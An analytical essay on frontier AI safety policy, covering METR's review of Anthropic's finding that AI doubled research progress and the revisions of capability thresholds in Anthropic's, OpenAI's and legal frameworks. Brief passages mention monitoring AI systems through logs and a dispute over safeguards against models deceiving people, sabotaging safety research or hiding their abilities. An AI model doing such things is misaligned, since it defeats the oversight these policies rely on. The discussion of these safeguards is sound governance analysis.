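Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the reports. METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its own findings depended on the missing material. It could also share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to develop AI faster.

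The second reason has some merit, because a report on the dangers of faster AI progress would be counterproductive if competitors learned from it how to speed up. But it is a better reason for withholding research methods than results. METR published the figure of 1.97 without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic could perhaps publish its forecast speed-up the same way, although even the forecast alone would show competitors how far ahead it expects to be.

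The redactions affect the most disputed parts of the verdict. METR could not share Anthropic's forecasts for future models, which are the basis of the November finding. Its reasons for crediting most of the acceleration to AI are also missing, as is the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The bottleneck analysis matters because the definition requires that further acceleration seem likely. METR found no clear bottleneck, but readers can't see which ones it considered.

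METR listed in a table which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Full publication would not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

METR's access was also limited, though much better than anyone else's outside Anthropic. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews without asking to try the unreleased models itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with publishing a lot of information in August that it did not have to disclose. But an outsider can't recalculate the November verdict with different assumptions, because the forecast is missing.

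### What the verdict changed in practice

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and internal attacks on its own safeguards that find more weaknesses than its public bug-bounty programmes do. Its risk reports will cover all of this, with at least one outside reviewer.

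None of these measures is a pause in training or a delay in release. Anthropic has a more demanding list for the whole industry, which it does not commit to meeting alone. That list includes security roughly at Security Level 4, a standard from the think tank RAND, and a strong argument that even users backed by powerful states would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote in the 10 November filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold and would publish further reports.

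The immediate effect was therefore much smaller than in August, when OpenAI paused training jobs because it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. This also made it easier for Anthropic to be cautious, since a company that had to stop training would have had far more reason to argue that 1.97 was below the threshold of 2, or that a forecast was not enough.

A late verdict could still do harm. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, as METR thinks plausible, nearly 17 weeks passed before it announced the finding. During that time, its researchers were relying more and more on AI whose work they might not fully follow. Anthropic warned investors that it "may lose visibility" into some of its processes as this continues, which is the problem the logs are meant to address.

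Anthropic notes in the policy that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter versions of the same measures. One such threshold could be set at a speed-up of 1.5. Anthropic was already reporting at least that much by late September, and 1.5 is also the lower end of METR's 95% interval for October. With that threshold, the company could have begun the lighter measures then, without first settling whether progress had doubled.

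## Thresholds fixed in advance and thresholds changed later

If Anthropic had adopted a threshold of 1.5 in late September 2026, it would have done so already knowing that it exceeded that level, and critics could have asked why it chose 1.5 rather than 1.4 or 1.7. Developers can avoid this problem through prespecification, which means fixing the threshold, the margin and the decision rule in writing before anyone sees the results.

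Reducing the margin after seeing a score makes it more likely that a model passes when it should fail. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a cutoff of 50%, and a model's true success rate is exactly 50%, so it should fail. With a 10-point margin, the model passes only if it scores 39% or less, which happens by chance about 2% of the time. With a 5-point margin, it passes at 44% or less, which happens about 14% of the time. A developer that plans on 10 points but settles for 5 after a disappointing score has therefore accepted a 14% risk of wrongly passing the model. If it would have cut the margin to 2 points had the score been slightly higher, the risk was 31%. Readers can't work out this risk from the published margin, because it depends on what the developer would have done with other scores.

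Prespecification doesn't make a threshold correct. If models become dangerous at 30%, a cutoff of 50% will clear dangerous models reliably, however early the developer wrote it down, and a developer that discovers such a mistake should change the number. How suspicious a change looks depends partly on what the developer changed:

- A developer might narrow the capability threshold from help with any chemical weapon to help with one that could cause a catastrophe.
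- Raising the test cutoff from 50% to 55% would pass the earlier model that scored 42% and failed with a 10-point margin.
- Cutting the safety margin from 10 points to 5 would also let that model pass.
- Weakening the safeguards that follow a fail leaves the verdict alone but makes a fail cheaper.

### The autonomy cutoff of 2023

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had the most explicit numbers, and within a year critics were disputing one of them. A model would need ASL-3 protections if it solved half of a set of autonomy tasks, with one success in ten tries counting as a solution. When Anthropic reported its tests of Claude 3 Opus in May 2024, it called the same 50% a "yellow line". Critics objected that the company was treating a trigger for stronger protections as only a warning. They argued that if the cutoff was too low, Anthropic should have amended the policy to raise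 it. The alleged change was therefore to the safeguards required at 50%, since the number had stayed the same.

An Anthropic employee replied that the difference was only in vocabulary. Inside the company, the yellow line was the score at which testers could no longer rule out the dangerous capability, and the red line was the capability itself. A model that reached the yellow line would still have needed the next level of protection.

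The policy could be read either way. One passage defined the ability by a 50% success rate on the tasks in an appendix, but the appendix described its five tasks as placeholders and the tests as warning signs. In October 2024, one of the critics withdrew the accusation and accepted that the policy had been ambiguous. Claude 3 Opus had not reached the cutoff, so the dispute didn't affect any verdict. But the dispute shows that a number fixed in advance is of limited use unless the developer also fixes the tasks and what happens when a model reaches that number.

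Anthropic acknowledged some departures from the policy that month. It had replaced the placeholder tasks without amending the policy, although one reading of the text required an amendment. The replacement changed the test cutoff even though the figure stayed at 50%, because solving half of a harder set of tasks takes more ability. Anthropic thought the new tasks were a better measure of work that takes an expert two to eight hours.

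The company also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety buffer it had set in advance, and that some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. It judged the risk minimal, although its tests had not confirmed the full buffer.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 15 October 2024, changed four parts of it. Anthropic raised the capability threshold by turning the autonomy level into a "checkpoint" that would prompt further tests instead of ASL-3 protections, because it had concluded that such abilities didn't need ASL-3. It replaced the sixfold margin with informal forecasts because it thought the science was too immature to support a precise buffer. It rewrote the ASL-3 safeguards as standards to meet instead of detailed measures. It also replaced prespecified tests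 and their cutoffs with a requirement to argue, using the best tests at the time, that a model was far enough below each threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still defines a capability threshold as "a prespecified level of AI capability". But after October 2024 the policy fixed only the wording of its thresholds in advance. The phrase "significantly help" is compatible with a cutoff of 40% or 60%, so fixing it does little to stop a developer from choosing the number that suits its result. Anthropic partly made up for this by accepting the burden of proof, though it also judged whether it had met that burden.

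### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 level of protection by the time it reached the level below, ASL-3. In May 2025, on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept this promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered early-warning tests for those capabilities, and that the current policy contained none.

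Both were partly right. By then the policy described abilities that Anthropic expected would require ASL-4 safeguards, such as bringing a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state weapons programme. But it left most details of those safeguards to a future update.

Anthropic had dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, in version 2.1. In the changelog at the back of the policy, Anthropic gave the reason that thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels. It would instead reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The version history on Anthropic's website didn't explicitly mention the dropped promise, but it linked to a marked-up copy that did.

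This change affected when Anthropic had to set its test cutoffs and safeguards, and didn't alter those already set. It still mattered for Opus 4, because Anthropic had to rule out the need for ASL-4. Under the original promise, outsiders could have seen the warning-sign tests before Anthropic trained the model.

The other change came on 14 May 2025, about a week before the release, and concerned safeguards that Anthropic was about to apply. ASL-3 security is meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Until then, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded from this requirement were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". It counted as sophisticated anyone who had persistent access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary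 access, so the standard no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal a model.

### The end of the pause commitment

Version 2.2 describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. If Anthropic could not protect a model to the required standard, it would restrict deployment and further training.

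Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and lists security against well-resourced states among the recommendations. Anthropic argued that the total risk depends on every developer, so if it paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This was by far the largest change to the safeguards, though the ASL-3 protections already in place stayed.

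An appendix still contains some commitments to delay. Anthropic will hold back development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all its competitors have strong protections that it has not matched yet. A "highly capable" model is one that meets the threshold for automated research, so the appendix has mattered more since Anthropic announced in November that it had met that threshold. Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause in other circumstances.

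The original commitment also included an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, traces how it widened. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless bad actor was close to causing a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In Williams and Freund's account, Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards that it could weaken if competitors were careless, whereas under version 3.0 it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or it has a clear lead.

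Version 3.0 also changed capability thresholds. Anthropic narrowed the threshold for known weapons to those with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", so help with a crude chemical agent that could kill a dozen people no longer meets it. Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the list. Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the policy, but suggest that Anthropic may now consider these risks unlikely to become catastrophic.

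On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower research threshold, the ability to do a junior researcher's whole job, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic removed that threshold two weeks later.

### How the thresholds changed from version 3.0 to 3.4

The wording of the remaining research threshold changed twice more in less than five months, in version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April 2026, and in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

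| Version | What counted as crossing the AI research threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | Lower threshold: doing the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. Higher threshold: roughly 1,000-fold growth in effective compute in one year |
| 3.0 | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling progress compared with the rate expected without significant AI help |
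| 3.4 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen without significant AI help |

Anthropic based version 2.2's figure of 1,000 on an estimate that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Fitting two years of that growth into one would mean a 1,225-fold increase (35 × 35), which Anthropic rounded down.

According to Anthropic, readers could take the wording in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to mean either doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies the pace of progress. The choice matters because the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in October would be far above a productivity threshold of 2.

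Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the later change with a case in which AI keeps progress steady. Suppose a company's best sustained pace without AI was 15 index points a year, but it would now gain only 8 without AI because the easy gains have run out. With AI, it gains 16. Under version 3.1, it meets that part of the threshold because it has doubled the pace it would expect without AI. Under version 3.4, it must also double its old pace of 15, so its 16 points fall well short of the 30 required.

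Anthropic added the condition for a sensible reason. It wants the threshold to mark the start of rapid self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI, and a steady pace doesn't fit. But the extra condition can only make the threshold harder to meet. It also took effect one week before 15 July, the date for which Anthropic privately estimated a speed-up just below 2.

The new wording probably didn't decide that verdict. METR's central benchmark figure for October, 1.9 times the earlier average rate, is below 2 with or without the extra condition. Anthropic also announced in November that it had met the threshold under the stricter definition, which suggests that it hadn't reworded the threshold to avoid such a finding.

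Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, an expert-backed team produce weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. A model now crosses it if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, meaning that a well-resourced team could use it to do work that otherwise requires one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The harm now only needs to be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

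The new threshold is therefore higher in how much a model must be able to do, and lower in how deadly the weapon must be. A model that halved the time an expert team needed to make an extremely deadly weapon could have crossed the old threshold, but would not cross the new one unless it could also stand in for the specialist. A model that replaced the specialist in designing a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would cross only the new one. In February, experts had found Opus 4.6 fast and broad but rarely original. This puts it more clearly below the threshold under the new wording, because a model with few original ideas is a poor substitute for a world-leading specialist.

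A change like this also affects whether the test cutoff is still suitable, even if the number stays the same. Anthropic had used a doubling of experts' scores as an important signal for its older threshold of substantial help to a state weapons programme. A doubling is a reasonable sign of substantial help, but it is much less informative about whether a model can replace a leading specialist. Anthropic would need a new test, or at least a new reason for the old cutoff.

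### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) announced that the company "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

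A model that reached the High threshold would still count as High, but the company would have to do less in response. OpenAI's trigger is stricter than Anthropic's was in version 2.2, because it requires a competitor to have released a dangerous system, while Anthropic could act if a competitor was only on track to pass a threshold.

The main argument for such a clause, as for judging marginal risk, is that withholding help prevents little harm if a competitor's model already gives it. By writing the conditions down in advance, OpenAI also made it harder for itself to weaken its safeguards quietly.

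Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was one focus of criticism. Its main weakness is that the protection OpenAI requires can depend on its least careful competitor. If that competitor has no safeguards, almost any safeguard is "more protective". The condition about overall risk is stricter, but its effect depends on the baseline, and OpenAI decides whether the adjustment meets that condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially in cybersecurity.

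The clause was still part of OpenAI's approach well into 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, and in September it was still applying the 2025 version. A rewrite was under way by August, so the next version may not include the clause.

### Arguments for keeping thresholds fixed

A fixed threshold with serious consequences gives a company a deadline. Some of the best evidence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and argued for loosening the old commitments. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse for weapons without something very much like its policy. Researchers prioritized classifiers that block dangerous requests largely because the policy created pressure to have them. Running the classifiers required cooperation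 from many departments with other priorities, and the policy helped secure it.

Fixed thresholds also counteract a bias that can affect honest people. Developers have much more reason to look for flaws in a threshold that blocks their model than in one that clears it. Even if every flaw they find is real, they will correct overly strict thresholds sooner than overly lenient ones, so the thresholds will become more lenient over time.

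Anthropic's record partly fits this pattern. It raised the autonomy threshold, narrowed the insider threats its security had to address, dropped the pause commitment and made the research threshold harder to meet. But it also added thresholds, including one for state weapons programmes in 2025 and one for sabotage by AI systems in 2026. Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which can also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally.

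### Arguments for revising them

Karnofsky replies that nobody understood the risks well enough in 2023 to know which commitments would still make sense later. The original idea assumed that tests would show when a model became dangerous, at a point where a warning could persuade governments to act. But Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could not show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused at the start of such a period might have to stay paused for a long time, with little chance of convincing anyone else to stop.

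He also argues that the old thresholds distorted Anthropic's work. The company couldn't build security strong enough to withstand attacks by states in the time available unless it paused, possibly for years. Staff could therefore either work on ambitious projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement didn't apply soon. Even the push for ASL-3 security may have drawn effort away from less glamorous measures that protect against more kinds of attack.

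The distortion extended to the verdicts. Because crossing one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or a slowdown, Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models were below them. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, fixing the wording of a threshold is not enough to protect the verdict, because a developer can still find reasons to judge that a model falls below it, especially when the verdict depends on a staff survey or an overall judgement.

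This is the best argument against fixed thresholds with drastic consequences. Lighter consequences are one possible answer. Another is to have someone else judge the models, since the pressure exists because the company judges its own. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that broad external review was not yet feasible because no established organisations existed to do it, and reply that the company could do more to help create them.

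Their assessment of version 3.0 is mixed. They reacted rather negatively at first, mainly because dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding the new transparency measures. Closer study made them more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would break. They also valued the Risk Reports and the public list of safety goals. They think that whether the update does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

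Most of Karnofsky's argument concerns commitments meant to last for years, so it applies much less to fixing a test's cutoff and margin a few weeks beforehand. Anthropic said it dropped prespecified tests in 2024 because good tests change too often for its board to approve them in advance. That is a reason not to require board approval, but staff could still write down the cutoff and margin before running each test. Anthropic has done this in some cases, including its cutoff for experts writing a virus protocol.

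A developer that wants to keep its cutoffs secret could deposit them before testing with a body such as a government AI safety institute or the Frontier Model Forum, which could later confirm that they had not changed. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic mentioned a private list of worrying weapons capabilities that it planned to share with these organizations.

### Telling correction from convenience

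Outsiders can't see a developer's motives, but they can check four things about a change.

The date of a threshold change is the first thing to check, because a change made before a developer has relevant results can't be a response to them. A change made just before a release deserves the most suspicion. Developers can largely prevent results from influencing thresholds by applying new thresholds only to models they have not yet begun to test.

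Loosening a threshold needs more explanation than tightening it, because tightening rarely helps the developer. Loosening may still be right, since thresholds can start out too strict, but the developer should be able to justify it with evidence about the danger rather than the difficulty of meeting the old threshold. Anthropic accepts a similar principle for its safety goals, which it intends to avoid making less ambitious just because it can't achieve them.

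Someone who doesn't need the release to go ahead should approve changes to thresholds. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company accountable. This is a stronger check than letting the testing team decide, but the two people who propose changes have also made the final decisions on whether models are below the thresholds.

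The most informative check is to rescore old results under both the old and new thresholds. If the verdict is the same, the change made no immediate difference, whatever the motive. Epstein's cutoff for the Australian medical test passes this check, because the verdict on the leading model was undecided at both 90% and 95%. Google could have reported whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the weapons alert threshold it used before revising its framework.

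#### The insider exclusion of May 2025

Anthropic made its ASL-3 security standard easier to meet by excluding sophisticated insiders about a week before it applied the standard to Claude Opus 4. It had decided after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 that its next top model would get ASL-3 protections, so it knew the standard would soon apply. Under the company's policy, the same people decided whether its security met the standard and proposed changes to the standard.

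Anthropic did give a reason based on the danger. It worried mainly that many people with little expertise would get access to an unguarded model, and it thought a widely shared way around the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. It also argued that only a few employees could steal the model. These points are reasonable, but a single employee who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded copy that nobody could take back.

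Anthropic didn't say in the changelog whether its security would have met the previous wording. Karnofsky later wrote that some people at the company had believed the goal included stopping technically sophisticated employees with authorised access, and that this would have been unrealistic in the time available. If the old wording did require that, Anthropic would probably have failed under it and passed under the new one. All four checks therefore suggest that the change was made for convenience, even though the reason Anthropic gave has some merit.

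#### The research thresholds in February 2026

The timing looks bad here too, since Anthropic removed the lower research threshold two weeks after admitting that it was getting harder to rule out. But Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, nine months before Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 against a cutoff of 0.6. The push to revise the policy therefore came before the difficult results, although Anthropic settled the final wording after them. The change again made the policy more lenient and went through the same kind of internal approval. But this time the company announced a complete rewrite and explained its reasoning, which exposed the change to much more outside criticism than a revised footnote would.

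Removing the threshold seems to have been fairly harmless at the time, because Anthropic had judged Opus 4.6 to be below it and the model was also below the higher threshold that remained. Even if Anthropic had judged the model to be above the old threshold, little would have changed, because the company already had the required security and had just published the required kind of risk report.

The safeguards required at the higher threshold did change. Under version 2.2, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress would have required at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop theft by states. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the current version of that threshold, its public commitments were instead a set of logs, tests and security projects. The definitions differ, so the same pace of progress might not have crossed the old threshold. If it had, Anthropic would have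 had to reach ASL-4 security, stop, or use its exit clause.

Karnofsky wrote in February that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years, with no plausible way to have the required security by then without a pause or something close to it. Anthropic therefore dropped a requirement it expected to be unable to meet, more than eight months before the requirement might have applied. It was open about the change and argued that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful companies. Whether that justifies the change depends on what its competitors would have done if it had stopped, which rescoring can't show.

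## What laws and reporting standards require, and what developers publish

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its requirement for ASL-4 security, a rule it had set for itself. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 now require large developers to assess severe risks, but both laws let developers choose the capability thresholds.

Both laws use numbers, but neither sets a test score, a success rate or an amount of help to an attacker at which a model counts as dangerous. The EU's stricter rules apply to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations), according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). California's SB 53 uses a figure ten times as high. It also defines a catastrophic risk as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes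 watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's compute threshold, even though US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. More efficient training could also put more capable models below the threshold, so from 2027 a state agency must report annually on whether to update it.

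### The EU's safety margin

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements on severe risks. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary. A company that signs it can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but following it is not conclusive proof.

A signatory must define tiers, which work like capability thresholds, for each of the main risks. The tiers must be "defined in terms of model capabilities" and "measurable", and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The signatory must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and justify why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

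The wording of many frameworks does not meet the "measurable" standard. A phrase such as "significantly help" could arguably qualify if the developer named an uplift trial and the result that would count as significant. Without that, two evaluators could put the model in different tiers based on the same scores.

Under the Code, a developer must incorporate a "safety margin" when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, errors in the assessment such as weak elicitation, and safeguards that people get around. The Code also tells developers to consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is useful because a developer can measure it. For example, if outside users had scored 4, 7 and 10 points higher with a company's last three models than the company had in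 its own tests, a 5-point margin would have been too small for two of the three.

The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, so a developer could defend either 5 points or 10 as "appropriate". That choice can affect whether a model is released, because a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and reassess, and if necessary withhold or recall the model. Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic suggests that these consequences tempt developers to choose the smaller margin.

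The Code protects against that temptation mainly by requiring disclosure to the regulator. Before release, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report with "details of the safety margins incorporated" and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification "would no longer hold". A developer that passed a model by 3 points could explain that a 3-point gain from better prompting would overturn the verdict, which amounts to reporting one end of a stability interval. The report must also include all relevant test results, the scoring method, the elicitation method, any applicable comparisons with people, and at least five random samples of the model's work on each relevant test. That is probably enough for the AI Office to run its own threshold sweep.

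The Code does less to ensure that developers set their thresholds before testing. A signatory must settle its framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, but it could have finished testing by then. Whenever it updates the framework, it must record how and why, with a version number and a date. The AI Office could compare that date with the test dates, so a developer that moved a tier after a bad result would at least have to explain the change.

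The Code also uses a moving baseline, like those in the dispute over marginal risk. It exempts a model from the security requirements if that model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But each stronger open release can exempt more models, even if their capabilities haven't changed.

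### What SB 53 requires

The part of SB 53 that covers frameworks, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The section therefore leaves the choice of thresholds to the company. It doesn't require them to be measurable, and it doesn't mention a safety margin.

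California's definition of catastrophe could still matter because its threshold is far lower than OpenAI's, which is thousands of casualties. A model that could help someone kill 200 people might fall below OpenAI's threshold but above California's. On a natural reading of the law, OpenAI has to describe how it would identify such a model, but it can still decide what level of ability should trigger safeguards.

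A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results with each new frontier model. A summary can omit the score or the cutoff, which prevents readers from recalculating the verdict. The developer may also redact trade secrets and information whose release could endanger security, if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full version for five years.

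A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore loosen a threshold, release a model a week later and wait another three weeks before explaining the change. If the law had applied in May 2025, Anthropic would probably have had to justify excluding sophisticated insiders from its security standard, but it could have released Claude Opus 4 first.

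A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cautions that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Violations may also be hard to detect. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General.

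*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written with a team Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment, is more favourable to the law's design. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management because they have much of the technical expertise, and government bodies check the companies' claims. The resulting evidence can then inform stricter rules. But according to the study, ten months after the law took effect, California has yet to decide how detailed frameworks should be and needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Until it decides, companies can comply with thresholds too vague for outsiders to test. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also passed laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

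### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan reported that the case could become the first test of the law. OpenAI had itself classified the model as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, so nobody disputed that it had crossed a threshold. The dispute was over which safeguards that classification required.

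According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had withheld full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale, and limited the riskier cybersecurity uses to vetted professionals. These safeguards protect against people misusing the model. The Midas Project argued that the framework also required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place.

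OpenAI replied that it needs those safeguards only when a model has High cybersecurity capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that he didn't find the documents ambiguous.

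Under the two readings, the same test results can lead to different obligations. If High cybersecurity capability alone is enough to require the safeguards, OpenAI owed them as soon as it classified the model. If autonomy is also necessary, the obligation depends on a second threshold that is much harder to measure. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

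OpenAI's defence needed the more lenient burden of proof as well as its reading of the clause. OpenAI reported that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy, which is enough under a rule that requires proof of danger. A precautionary rule would have required OpenAI to show that the model lacked the ability. The Midas Project argued that it couldn't, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) does place the model below the High threshold for AI self-improvement, but that is a different ability from long-range autonomy.

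OpenAI also published its clarification with the release, when it already knew the test results. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule beforehand. The law's 30-day requirement may not apply, since it covers material modifications and OpenAI presented the new wording as an explanation of what it had always meant. The law's protection for good-faith statements applies to the ban on misleading statements, not to the duty to comply with the framework, so a court could have to decide what the clause required.

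The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law demands very little, because a company can choose its own plan and change it as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. The law may also encourage vaguer thresholds, because a company is less likely to be caught breaking an ambiguous clause.

### What STREAM asks for

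In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist that would make such vagueness easier to spot in reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. They developed it with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Like reporting guidelines for clinical trials, it assesses how clearly a developer reports a test, so a poor test can still score well if the developer describes it fully.

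Under the checklist, a developer should report which results on each test would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. It should also report the uncertainty in the score, the number of runs, results under alternative conditions, and a human baseline or the reason there isn't one. For its overall conclusion, the developer should give "falsification" conditions, meaning results that would have changed that conclusion, and say whether it registered them in advance. It should also report how much time it allowed for interpreting the results before release and any notable disagreements about them.

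Stating falsification conditions requires more of a developer than listing cutoffs. Anthropic published cutoffs for its research tests of Claude Opus 4.5 but passed the model even though it exceeded most of them. To judge how firm that verdict was, readers would have needed to know which combination of scores and survey answers would have reversed it.

STREAM's checklist has no item asking what the verdict would be under a different cutoff. But if a developer reported its scores, their uncertainty and its rule-out results as the checklist asks, readers could do most of a threshold sweep themselves. When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The same arrangement would work for a developer that wanted to keep its cutoffs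 secret.

### How published reports score

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, which predate STREAM. They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. For most tests, two of them scored the report independently, then all three settled any disagreements. They let the companies object before finalising the scores.

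OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria on one test but only 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic managed at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. Seven of the 23 criteria went unmet in all three reports. None of the companies gave concrete falsification conditions, an example question or full elicitation details.

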